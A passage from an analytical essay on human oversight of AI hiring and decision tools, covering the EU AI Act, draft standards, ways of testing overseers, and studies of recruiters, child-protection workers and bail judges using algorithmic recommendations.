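These principles can conflict. An auditor who moves on every two years may leave just as they begin to understand the system. Groups can correct individual errors, but they can also amplify them. Laux questions the AI Act's rule that two people must verify a biometric match, because two judgements are almost always too few for errors to cancel out. If the aim is better judgement, a third person should join them, though two may still be enough to deter one dishonest official.

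The principles would make it harder for a careless or self-interested overseer to do damage, but they are less help to the two conscientious recruiters who disagree about fairness. Laux accepts that preventing bad oversight is easier than producing good outcomes, because somebody has to decide what a good outcome is.

### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues offer a more practical design, which grew out of the Dagstuhl seminar. They divide oversight into at least three layers. People in the real-time layer watch individual outputs and can correct them before they cause harm. Those in the systemic layer look for patterns over days or weeks and can retrain the system or reorganise the work around it. Those in the compliance layer enforce legal and contractual duties. People in every layer monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene, and they can pass a problem to another layer. Gaube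 and colleagues also provide a template for organisations to record who does what in each layer.

Gaube and colleagues completed the template for a tool that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. Its known weakness is transcription. Poor sound lowers an applicant's score, and the errors are worse for people whose first language isn't English. Gaube and colleagues do not say which questions of value belong to which layer, but the tasks they assign imply an answer.

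| Layer | Overseer in the hiring case | What they watch | Question of value they would face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Sound quality and transcription errors for each applicant | How unreliable must a score be before it is unfair to use it? |
| Systemic | Technician | Technical benchmarks and fairness measures across groups | Which measures matter, and how far may one drift before an alarm? |
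| Compliance | Compliance officers | Problems that the others report | Is this gap unfair, and is it bad enough to stop the tool? |

This is an improvement on a lone recruiter, because somebody now has the job of looking at the totals. But the completed template contains no figure for an acceptable gap, and it leaves the overseers in every layer to act on their training, their duties and "their own discretion". A technician who chooses the point at which the dashboard turns red is deciding about fairness, perhaps without realising it. The medical example in the same paper is better in this respect, because a radiology governance committee can restrict the AI system to certain groups of patients, so a radiologist does not have to settle that question during a shift.

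### Does moving responsibility upward let everyone escape it?

One objection is that once responsibility belongs to "the institution", no person has it. Gaube and colleagues feared a version of this problem, diffusion of responsibility, in their own hiring case. They mention two designated overseers, but the completed template describes three kinds, so even the number of overseers is unclear.

A warning could easily get lost. Suppose the technician notices that women's selection rate is two-thirds of men's and alerts the other two layers. The compliance officer isn't sure the gap is unfair and asks the human resources group, which defines the hiring process. The hiring manager, who is responsible for individual applicants, finds nothing wrong with any particular recording. The rejections go out on Friday, even though everyone has done what the template asks.

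An agency could also use public approval as an excuse, pointing to the vote as it once pointed to its overseer. *AI CHAOS!*, a 2026 workshop on human oversight, warns that poorly designed oversight can create illusions of safety while obscuring who is accountable. That warning also applies to elaborate institutional procedures, which may be more convincing than a single recruiter's signature.

The objection is strong against vague institutional responsibility, but it is not a reason to return to the lone overseer, who had the responsibility without the power. Gaube and colleagues call for clearer roles and accountability mechanisms. For the hiring tool, that should mean that each question in the table's last column has a deadline and one named person who makes the final decision, and that nobody sends rejections until that person answers. Green's written justification also helps if it names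 its authors, because someone who told the public that recruiters would catch 80% of faulty shortlists can then be asked why the recruiters caught 40%. If Kiener is right that responsibility does not shrink when more people share it, the technician and the compliance officer cannot excuse themselves by blaming each other.

### When the institution has not decided

Many institutions will not have done any of this by the time an overseer needs an answer. Green's proposal still leaves operators with some responsibility, and Elish's argument does not imply that they never deserve blame. The recruiter still decides, among other things, whether to look at the totals, report them accurately, and sign a statement that the process was fair.

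The recruiter lacks the standing to choose an acceptable gap for the employer. The recruiter should tell a manager in writing that nobody has set one, and ask who will. Until someone answers, the recruiter should prefer whatever is easiest to undo. Holding the rejections for two days delays the employer a little, whereas an applicant who receives one may accept another job. The recruiter should also decline to certify a check that nobody made. A written record protects the recruiter from being blamed for the employer's failure to decide, and it makes that failure visible to the people who could correct it.

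Overseers who believe fairness is the institution's responsibility may stop looking for unfairness. Layers of review and approval depend on reports from people close to the work, so institutional oversight still needs fairly conscientious overseers, even though it is meant not to rely on them.

### Who should have set the gap, and before whom?

If the employer is a city, the head of its personnel department should have proposed a limit before buying the tool and defended it at an open meeting of the elected council. The department would have had to present the ratio of 0.67 from a trial, explain how it defined "qualified", and say what the alternative would cost. If each interview cost €150, an invented figure, the 154 extra interviews that satisfy both fairness measures would cost €23,100 per round. A resident could have asked why a career break counted against anyone. The council could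 then have paid for the interviews, accepted the gap for stated reasons, or refused the tool.

A private employer has no electorate, and Green's proposal does not cover it, but Laux suggests that principles designed for public institutions can be relevant to private ones. The closest equivalent would be for the company's directors to set the limit, since the head of recruitment has a budget to protect and the provider has a product to sell. The directors should justify the limit to someone who can speak for applicants. Worker representatives are an imperfect choice because they represent people who already have jobs. A public equality body would be better placed if it had the staff to review such cases. The employer could also publish the limit and the reasons for it in the job advertisement.

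Neither arrangement guarantees a fair result. Applicants who live outside the city have no vote on its council, and a majority may accept a gap that disadvantages other people. A court could still find the approved limit discriminatory. But the council or the directors would then have to defend a choice they had made openly, and the recruiter would answer only for keeping the shortlist within the limit and getting the figures right.

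## The view that risk management and technical standards should fix what is enough

If every council and board of directors set its own limit, a provider that sold one hiring tool to 200 employers could face 200 different limits. Supporters of technical standards want to settle much of the question once, with a method that engineers already use for machines and medical devices. Experts agree on a procedure for deciding how much risk is acceptable, a standards body publishes it, and companies follow it and keep evidence that they did. The overseer then deals with a risk that somebody has already identified and measured.

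### The steps of risk management

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is a draft standard that applies this method to AI. CEN and CENELEC are European standards organisations whose members are national standards bodies. The draft is mainly for providers. For the hiring tool, a provider would work through roughly these steps:

1. Identify the hazards. The provider considers what the tool is for, how people might foreseeably misuse it, and how a fault could lead to harm. One hazard is a criterion that penalises career breaks, and the resulting harm is a capable applicant's lost interview.
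2. Estimate probability and severity. The tool misses 70 of the 280 qualified applicants, so a qualified applicant has a 25% chance of a wrongful rejection. Somebody also has to place the severity of a lost interview on a scale, perhaps as "moderate".
3. Compare the estimate with acceptance criteria. If the provider's limit is 30%, the tool passes. If the limit is 20%, the same tool fails.
4. Treat the risks that are too high, by redesigning the tool or adding safeguards.
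5. Judge what remains, for each hazard and for the system as a whole, and repeat the process if experience after the sale shows that the estimates were wrong.

The draft covers harm to other people and excludes risks that organisations themselves face, such as what a discrimination claim would cost a company. It also makes management responsible for the policy for setting acceptance criteria, so an engineer should not have to make up the 20% or the 30% on the day of the test.

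### What Article 9 leaves to judgement

*Article 9* of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's website, requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a process like this. Under paragraph 5, the provider's measures must leave a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable". The paragraph does not specify who judges this or by what measure. Providers must also test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand, but the article sets no threshold.

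Under the draft standard, the provider judges whether the residual risk is acceptable, taking account of what people in the field currently accept as good practice. Providers must set objective criteria, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A criterion can be objective in the sense that two inspectors who apply it get the same result. The 20% and 30% limits are both objective in that sense, but applying them would not show inspectors which one is right. An annex offers guidance on criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but providers do not have to follow it.

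Article 9 also sets an order for treating risks. Providers must first eliminate or reduce them through design, as far as technically feasible. They then add controls for the risks they cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Human oversight comes late in this order, since Article 14 aims it particularly at risks that persist after the other requirements are applied. Gaube and colleagues likewise describe human oversight as a safety layer within a larger risk management system, and perhaps the final safeguard.

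This late position makes the provider's calculation depend on people it has never met. If its limit is 20% and the tool misses 25%, the provider could instruct recruiters to re-read some rejections and predict that this will bring the figure below 20%. The tool is then acceptable only if employers give their recruiters enough time to do this. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so an employer that allows ten minutes for 740 rejections creates a risk largely outside the provider's assessment.

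Some proposals match the form of oversight to the level of risk. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes that people monitor low-risk systems and step in when something goes wrong, but take part in individual decisions when the risk is medium or high. In especially sensitive settings, they would keep ultimate authority over the system. This could help an employer plan its staffing, but it doesn't establish how much oversight is enough, because a recruiter takes part in the decisions whether they open one rejected application or all 740.

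### The presumption of conformity

Providers do not have to use European harmonised standards, but they have a strong reason to. Once the European Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this "presumption of conformity" shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who must show that the system does not comply.

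Suppose a listed standard accepted a test in which overseers had to catch 14 of 20 planted errors. A provider whose overseers caught 14 would not have to defend that threshold. An authority that thought it too low would have to prove that oversight was ineffective despite the result. The presumption therefore gives a provider more protection than tug owners got from following the custom of their trade.

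But according to the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, the presumption concerns the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers. The employer's duties are in Article 26, so the provider's compliance does not show that the employer chose a competent recruiter or gave that person any authority. It also does not show that a shortlist complies with discrimination law.

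### Where the standards stand in December 2026

The standards are late. They were originally due in April 2025, according to slides on the website of the Council of the European Union. In October 2025 the standards organisations adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

The first finished standard for the Act, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management framework, including governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that the Official Journal listed it on 14 October 2026. The standard helps a provider show that it is well organised, but it was not written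 to specify how well an overseer must perform.

That task belongs to a set of standards called the AI trustworthiness framework. In its December 2025 guideline, AESIA, the Spanish supervisor, still expected the framework's first part to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together. Oversight now has a separate draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from DIN, the German standards body. DIN published the English text on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

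The draft is much more detailed than Article 14. It has clauses on how quickly an overseer must react, on overload, and on systems too fast for anyone to intervene in real time. It divides oversight into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. A recruiter's check of a finished shortlist would probably count as retrospective review. The draft sets separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. It also limits residual risk when the provider leaves oversight measures to the deployer, presumably so that overseers don't have to make up for poor design.

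The draft has a clause on testing for automation bias as well as one on awareness. If the testing clause stays in the final standard, a provider could no longer rely on a warning in the manual, as Laux and Ruschemeier feared providers would. But DIN describes the draft as primarily for organisations that put systems on the market or into service, so it will offer less help to an employer that only uses one.

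International standards are further along but have less effect under the Act. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, have brought ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, to the last stage before publication. It offers organisations of every type guidance on human control and monitoring throughout a system's life. ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) specifies how an organisation should establish and keep improving a management system for AI. The European Commission found that this standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management the Act requires, and asked for a new European standard. Companies therefore probably cannot rely on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to satisfy the EU.

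In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework groups organisations' work under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and includes defining and documenting processes for human oversight. NIST left each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. An American employer that follows the whole framework must therefore still choose its own limit, as must a European provider that follows the draft on risk management.

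### What standards can do better than a lone overseer

Even a standard without that number can improve oversight. A company that makes hiring software may have programmers but no one who knows why people stop checking a reliable machine. A standards committee can bring in psychologists and publish what they know in a form that programmers can use. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the latest research on automation bias, because the Act's one-line definition leaves out decades of findings.

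A common test method also makes results comparable. Suppose one provider reports that overseers caught 90% of its tool's errors, and another reports 70%. If the first planted obvious errors and the second planted subtle ones, an employer cannot tell from those figures which tool people oversee better. If both used the same test, the employer could choose the better one, and providers would have a commercial reason to improve.

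Like clear rules, standards also have the advantage of leaving less to the discretion of whoever is in charge. Andreas Splittgerber, a technology lawyer quoted in TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026), described the Act's text as very broad and the standards as the "very clear list" that companies need. Small companies may need such a list most. Langer and colleagues warn that uncertainty about compliance could discourage businesses that can't afford a compliance department from using AI at all.

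Whatever the wording of a particular standard, requiring a provider to record its limit before testing also makes the limit hard to change afterwards. If the provider wrote 20% in January and the tool missed 25% in March, it has to improve the tool or explain in writing why 25% is acceptable.

### The criticism that standards bodies make value choices

Critics object that a committee can make a moral choice while appearing to settle a technical one. Kandikatla and Radeljić, who want a repeatable, risk-based process, accept that AI standards are "not inherently objective or impartial" but reflect institutional priorities, politics and culture. In the example of the planted errors, a committee that chose 14 out of 20 would be accepting that overseers may miss three errors in ten. The applicants who bear those errors cannot vote the committee out, and they may not read its work, since DIN sells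 the draft on oversight for €105.20 and up.

The drafts so far suggest that the committees may instead leave the choice to companies. The draft on risk management does so, much as Laux and Ruschemeier expected. If neither the legislators nor the committee chooses an acceptable gap between men and women, the choice falls to the provider, who wants to sell the tool.

Defenders reply that these committees are less private than they look. The Commission requests the standards, sends officials to observe the meetings, and reviews each text before listing it. The AI committee includes experts from industry, society and academia, and has a group to help more kinds of people take part. ANEC, which represents consumers, contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The European Ombudsman, who investigates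 EU institutions, has nevertheless questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive the process is.

These safeguards can improve a standard, but people can attend meetings without influencing the result. The Commission's review has a more basic limit because it checks whether a standard accurately reflects the Act, and the Act doesn't specify an acceptable gap. Reviewers could reject a standard that ignored discrimination altogether, but they would have no legal figure for choosing between minimum ratios of 0.7 and 0.8.

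Another reply is that committees are right not to set a single limit, because a hiring tool and a medical scanner need different ones. This is a good argument against a universal limit, but it does not justify letting the provider choose one privately. A standard could require providers to tell customers and authorities the limit for each use, the reasons for it, and which groups are most likely to bear the remaining errors. The provider would still make the first choice, but others could challenge it before the tool was used.

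### Checking documents or testing people

Whoever sets the limit, an inspector needs a way to find out whether overseers meet it. Langer and colleagues compare two methods, a checklist and a trial with real overseers. The checklist is cheaper, but there is no natural point at which to stop adding questions. After asking whether the recruiter has had training, an inspector could ask how many hours it lasted, whether it covered career breaks, and how long each shift is. It is also unclear how often to repeat the checks, or whether evidence of a failure should trigger a new check.

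Langer and colleagues warn that companies may also justify their arrangements after the fact. An employer that gave its recruiter no chart of selection rates could tell an auditor that charts distract people from individual applicants.

Tests provide better evidence. They can also compare designs, for example by giving half the recruiters explanations of the tool's scores and the other half only the scores. But a useful test may need many cases. Suppose a standard required overseers to catch 80% of wrongful rejections. A recruiter who caught 16 out of 20 would score 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. Catching 160 out of 200 would narrow the range to between 74% and 85%. In the hiring example, only about one rejection in eleven is wrongful. At that rate, a test with 200 wrongful rejections would need more than 2,100 applications, or 176 hours of reading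 at five minutes each. Several recruiters could share the work, but the result would then describe the group, and one careless member might go unnoticed.

The results may not apply elsewhere, either. Recruiters who do well with applications for accounting jobs may do worse with applications for nursing jobs, and an update to the tool may change the errors it makes. Langer and colleagues think that reliable conclusions may require combining many studies, and that companies will need people trained in psychology or the study of how people use computers.

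They suggest combining the two methods by running a test when the checklist doesn't give a clear result. This is sensible if the inspector is strict about what counts as clear. If the checklist shows that an overseer has no stop button or no authority, no test is needed. But when every box is ticked, the inspector still doesn't know whether the overseer catches errors, so the test should still be run for a tool that affects thousands of people.

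The test also has to match the purpose of oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways overseers can reduce harm: taking over when a system fails, catching its errors, and working with it so well that the combination outperforms either alone. A recruiter who can read applications by hand when the tool crashes would pass a test of the first ability without showing either of the other two.

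Laux raised the problem that people disagree about what makes a shortlist fair, and no test avoids it. For example, Langer and colleagues ask whether a monitoring tool has succeeded if it detects only one type of unfairness.

### Which 160 rejections should the recruiter read?

Suppose the provider instructs the recruiter to re-read some of the 740 rejections, and the recruiter has time for 160, which takes a little over 13 hours at five minutes each. Assume for now that the provider's labels are right, and that the recruiter recognises and shortlists every qualified applicant among the 160. The tool has wrongly rejected 50 men and 20 women.

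If the recruiter draws the 160 at random, they read 21.6% of the 740 rejections. On average they find the same share of the 70 missed applicants, about 15 people (11 men and 4 women), leaving about 55 still missed. Men's selection rate rises from 30% to 31.8% and women's from 20% to 21.1%, so the ratio of women's rate to men's is almost unchanged at 0.66.

If the recruiter reads only women's applications, they get through half of the 320 that were rejected and find on average 10 of the 20 missed women. That leaves 60 missed applicants, including all 50 men. The shortlist now has 90 of the 400 women, or 22.5%, and the ratio rises to 22.5/30, or 0.75. The table also includes a plan few people would propose, in which the recruiter reads only men's applications.

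| Plan | Qualified applicants found | Still missed | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No re-reading | 0 | 70 | 30% | 20% | 0.67 |
| 160 at random | 15 | 55 | 31.8% | 21.1% | 0.66 |
| 160 women's | 10 | 60 | 30% | 22.5% | 0.75 |
| 160 men's | 19 | 51 | 33.2% | 20% | 0.60 |

The random sample produces fewer errors than reading only women's applications, leaving five fewer qualified people without an interview. A provider that allowed at most 20% of qualified applicants to be missed would accept the random plan, which misses 19.6%, and reject the women-only plan, which misses 21.4%. If it instead required a ratio of at least 0.7, it would reject the random plan and accept the women-only plan. Both limits are precise, and an inspector could check either.

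The men-only plan finds the most errors. About 12% of the rejected men are qualified, compared with about 6% of the rejected women, so the recruiter finds more errors per hour among the men. But an employer worried about women's low selection rate would be unlikely to accept a plan that lowers the ratio to 0.60. Anyone who rejects the plan is using a criterion other than the number of errors.

A risk manager might try to include that concern by rating a woman's wrongful rejection as more severe than a man's. Reading women's applications would then prevent more harm only if a woman's wrongful rejection counted at least 1.9 times as much as a man's. The figures give no reason to choose 1.9 over 1 or 3, so people who disagree about fairness would now disagree about the severity ratings.

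People could reasonably disagree about the women-only plan. Its defenders would point out that women have the lower selection rate and that every woman it adds is qualified. Its critics would reply that it denies 50 qualified men any chance of a second reading because of their sex, which may itself be unequal treatment. The plan also fails the provider's own fairness measure, since the final shortlist would contain 87.5% of the qualified women and 75% of the qualified men.

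The calculation changes if the labels are wrong. If the provider has mislabelled 40 capable women because of career breaks, the rejected women include 40 to 60 qualified applicants instead of 20. Reading 160 women's applications would then find 20 to 30 of them, more than the 19 qualified men found by reading the same number of men's applications. The recruiter would therefore correct more errors by reading the women's applications, even if errors against men and women count equally. This part of the dispute is factual, and the recruiter can investigate it by reading a sample from each group.

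If the instructions don't specify a plan and the recruiter finds nothing wrong with the labels, re-reading a random sample of the rejected applications is the easiest choice to defend. Every rejected applicant gets the same chance of a second reading, and the shortlist should contain about 80% of the qualified people of each sex, which keeps to the provider's measure. The recruiter should still report the ratio of 0.66 to the employer, because re-reading at random hasn't narrowed the gap.

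## Does room for judgement improve the decisions overseers make?

All of those re-reading plans were based on a recruiter who recognises every qualified applicant, but real recruiters make mistakes. Supporters of clear rules and technical standards expect that overseers who are free to use their own judgement will favour people they like and treat similar applicants differently. Supporters of the other views would leave overseers some room for judgement, in the hope that they will catch problems the rule-makers did not foresee, such as the tool marking down a capable woman for a career break.

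In the hiring example, we can test a recruiter's judgement by comparing their reversals with random ones. The tool rejected 740 people, 70 of them wrongly, so 40 rejections reversed at random would include about four qualified applicants. A recruiter whose 40 reversals include 25 qualified people has good judgement, while one whose reversals include only four has added 36 pointless interviews. The case for discretion would also be weaker if two recruiters given the same pile chose different people, or if they reversed rejections more readily for one sex among equally qualified applicants. A smaller gap between men and women is weaker evidence for either side, because a recruiter can narrow it by correcting errors or by making new ones.

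Overseers who are free to use their own judgement may make better decisions than the system alone, but worse ones than overseers given a short written list of reasons for overriding it. The main studies compare people with systems, or people with and without a system, but none tests such a list.

### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, and in a separate game they received a loan and decided how much to repay. The researchers then trained systems to predict who would do well.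 The "fair" systems used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" systems also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from the two countries each chose between twelve pairs of these applicants. Human resources staff chose whom to hire for the adding task, and bankers chose whom to lend to. 460 professionals decided alone, 474 saw a fair system's grades, and 477 saw a generic system's grades. The researchers told the fair group that relying on the system would prevent discrimination, and the generic group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Everyone who saw grades could ignore them, and all the professionals earned more if they chose applicants who performed well.

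Most people made little use of the advice. Even when a system graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair systems no more often than the discriminatory ones.

The systems still influenced who was chosen. People who decided alone favoured women and Germans. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the centre's longer report (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), estimates that being the woman in a mixed pair raised an applicant's chances by about four percentage points. According to the published paper, this bias against men disappeared with the fair systems and became a bias against women with the generic ones. The generic systems also pushed choices against Italians, while the fair systems did not reduce the nationality bias. The longer report is inconsistent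 about the gender result. One chapter describes the generic systems as reducing discrimination against men, while the summary describes a new bias against women. The safer conclusion is that these systems moved choices towards men, which is consistent with both descriptions.

Participants had stated beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred. Those preferences affected their choices about as much with a system as without one, so a fair system didn't restrain people's preferences or help them discriminate more precisely. Participants also rated the fair and generic systems as equally fair, although the researchers had told them which kind they were using.

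These results support people who distrust discretion. Overseers who knew that a system discriminated were no more careful with it, and overseers with a fair system still acted on their own preferences. But participants had very little basis for good judgement, because they saw only the same few characteristics that the generic systems used, with no application to read and nobody to telephone. Without a system, they chose no better than chance. The stakes were also low. According to the longer report, human resources staff with the generic system hired people who solved about 60 sums, and would have hired people who solved about 65 if they had followed its advice. The difference was worth about 84 cents at the experiment's rates.

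Everyone also had the same discretion, since nobody had to follow a system or a written rule, so the experiment doesn't directly measure what discretion adds. Men would probably have gained a larger advantage if people had followed the generic systems every time, so ignoring the advice reduced the discrimination. But this doesn't suggest good judgement, because people ignored the fair advice just as often.

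In later interviews, thirteen participants said they saw their role as representing their employer, and put its interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. One German banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Sterz and colleagues would say that such an overseer lacks fitting intentions. Interviews with thirteen volunteers can't show how common this attitude is, but they suggest that giving overseers more freedom won't produce fairer decisions if they think fairness is someone else's job. Although the interviewees had complete discretion, they also asked for guidance on when to override a system and for feedback on whether decisions had turned out well.

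### Recruiters with a recommender over 27 months

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, had much more information. They search a database of over 180,000 CVs and contact candidates who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, a recommender has first shown them 100 suggestions. They can check the list and then search for more people, or skip it and search on their own. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025.

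Their measure, conditional demographic parity, is the share of available women whom recruiters contacted divided by the share of available men whom they contacted. It is the same kind of ratio as in the hiring example, but for contacts instead of interviews. "Conditional" means that researchers can limit the comparison to a chosen pool, such as qualified candidates. The main results used every CV online that month, so the ratio does not show whether the men and women were equally suited to the jobs.

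| Who chose the candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Recommender alone, taking its top suggestions | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who checked the list, all contacts | 0.854 |
| The same recruiters, contacts from the list only | 0.791 |
| The same recruiters, contacts from their later searches | 0.876 |

Recruiters and the recommender together came closest to equal chances. The paper reports their advantage over recruiters alone as 0.063, but the difference between the two scores (0.854 and 0.813) is 0.041. The reported figure matches the difference between the later searches (0.876) and recruiters alone.

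This advantage may not come from the recommender at all. Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to check the list, often based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed, so the vacancies where they checked it differed from the others from the start. For those vacancies, the recommender's own top suggestions had a ratio of 0.710, slightly better than its average across all vacancies. If those jobs suited more of the women in the database, that could explain some of the 0.041.

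A comparison within the vacancies where recruiters checked the list avoids this problem. The recommender's top suggestions had a ratio of 0.710, and the people recruiters chose from its list had a ratio of 0.791, so here the recruiters' choices reduced the gap that the system would have left. The ratio also rose with the attention candidates received, from 0.734 for those whose summary a recruiter saw, to 0.783 for those whose CV a recruiter opened, to 0.854 for those a recruiter contacted.

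Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, perhaps without realising it. But Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from recruiters, so they would have had to guess a candidate's sex from other details. The recommender may instead have learned a preference for men from earlier recruiters, who could see names and photos, and current recruiters may not share that preference.

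The study also provides some evidence about how consistent recruiters were with one another. Differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in the ratio, much less than critics of discretion might expect. But recruiters contacted only about 23 people per vacancy, so chance alone would make the ratio vary a lot between vacancies. Real differences between recruiters could be a small share of that variation and still matter to candidates.

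A fairer ratio did not seem to reduce quality by the one available measure. Vacancies with more equal ratios received very slightly more positive replies from candidates. Jobindex does not know whom companies hired, so nobody can tell whether recruiters found better people than the recommender would have. Kaya works for Jobindex, and the results come from one company in one country. Even with recruiters involved, women were under-represented in 85% of job categories.

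### Child protection workers and bail judges

Earlier studies of American public officials had produced conflicting results. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a screening tool to score reports of possible child abuse or neglect. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in 2020 that hotline staff were less likely to follow the tool's score when it was faulty. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes another Allegheny study, which found that the tool's decisions alone would have been racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding erroneous decisions.

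A smaller racial gap doesn't show that children were safer. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, measured safety directly in another American county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random subset of the trial's 4,681 reports, they could look at a score from 1 to 20 that predicted a child's risk of removal into foster care. They did not have to look at it or follow it. With the score available, hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

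Workers did not choose which children to investigate by score alone. The score summarised a family's past records, and notes from team meetings suggest that this gave workers more time to consider what it omitted, such as how the new allegation fitted the family's history. A high score also doesn't mean that another visit would help. Racial, ethnic and other gaps in harm to children roughly halved, but these changes were not statistically significant, and only 4% of the children were Black.

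The trial randomised access to the score and left the workers' discretion unchanged, so it shows that a score can help people who have discretion. It could not directly test whether their discretion improved on the score, because the law and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills used their data to estimate how such a group would have done, and concluded that the workers probably did better. That is good evidence, but weaker than the evidence on injuries.

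From June 2011, Kentucky law recommended that judges release defendants with low or moderate risk scores without money bail. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk" over the telephone. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of 2019 work by the economist Alex Albright, judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, which widened the racial gap in releases. If judges had always followed the recommendation, defendants who received it would have been treated alike.

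Overrides were also very common. The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that full compliance would have raised the release rate of low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points. The rate actually rose by four points, from 63% to 67%.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) later examined how the recommendations affected judges' incentives. In Albright's model, judges choose the option with less expected blame. Releasing someone without money bail carries an expected blame of p × m, where p is the chance that the person misses court or is rearrested, and m is the blame the judge would then face. Requiring money bail carries an expected blame of q × d, where q is the chance that the person stays in jail, and d is the blame for keeping them there.

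Suppose, using invented numbers, that p is 0.2 and m is 10. The judge's expected penalty is then 2 for release and 1.5 for requiring money, so the judge requires money. If a lenient recommendation halves the blame for a bad outcome, because the judge can point to the law, the expected penalty for release falls to 1 and the judge chooses release.

After June 2011, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%. Most judges already knew defendants' risk levels, so this rise was larger than expected if the recommendations only conveyed information. Some judges may have started using the risk levels only when the law required it. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off. This is compatible with the small rise in total releases,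 since many defendants had previously paid to get out.

Employers may create similar incentives. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, an article about Albright's research, that in some decisions mistakes come to light only when the decision-maker is lenient. A judge hears about a released defendant who commits a crime, but cannot learn whether a jailed one would have behaved well. Likewise, a recruiter who reverses a rejection may be blamed if the new employee performs badly, but nobody finds out when a capable applicant is wrongly rejected.

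### What people had where judgement helped

| Setting | Information beyond the system's output | Guidance and feedback | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Research Centre experiment | Almost none | No advice on overriding and no results | Less than a euro at stake |
| Jobindex | Full CVs and their own searches, with gender hidden | A target number of contacts, and candidates' replies | Employer can see how candidates respond |
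| Child protection trial | The new allegation and other records | Discussion in a team led by a supervisor | A missed case could lead to serious harm |
| Kentucky bail hearings | Details of the case, heard by telephone | A recommendation that a few words could override | Blame mainly for releasing the wrong person |

Jobindex recruiters and child protection workers seem to have improved on their systems, and both could learn things that the systems had missed or ignored. This extra information is the clearest difference between those two settings and the Joint Research Centre's experiment. In the hiring example, the recruiter therefore has good reason to reconsider applicants with career breaks, because the applications explain those breaks and the provider's criteria may not take the explanations into account. The recruiter has much less reason to think they can weigh the tool's own scores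 better than the tool does.

Kentucky's judges also had extra information, so information alone isn't enough to improve decisions. They decided within minutes, based on what an officer told them by telephone, and had more to fear from one kind of mistake than the other. A reason as vague as "flight risk" gave a reviewer very little to check.

Jobindex also offers some support for rules. Its recruiters were free to choose, but only after the company had hidden candidates' names, photos and gender. This makes it harder to favour one sex, while leaving recruiters free to judge experience and skills. Judgement also worked well in the child protection teams, where having to discuss each case with colleagues limited how workers could misuse it.

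The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews asked for guidance, but the evidence on it is thin. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington laboratory study in which bias fell by 13% when participants began with a test for unconscious bias. This suggests preparation can help a little, but it doesn't show whether written criteria lead to better overrides.

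### An experiment that could settle the question

These settings differ in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference mattered most. A better experiment would vary the overseers' freedom and their information separately, using the same tool and the same kind of job.

Several employers could ask all their applicants to take a skills test whose results neither the tool nor the recruiters see. The test would show who could do the job, including among people whom the tool rejected. The researchers would then assign recruiters at random to four groups:

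- override only for reasons on a written list, seeing a short summary of each applicant;
- override only for reasons on the list, seeing the full application;
- override for any reason they write down, seeing the summary;
- override for any reason they write down, seeing the full application.

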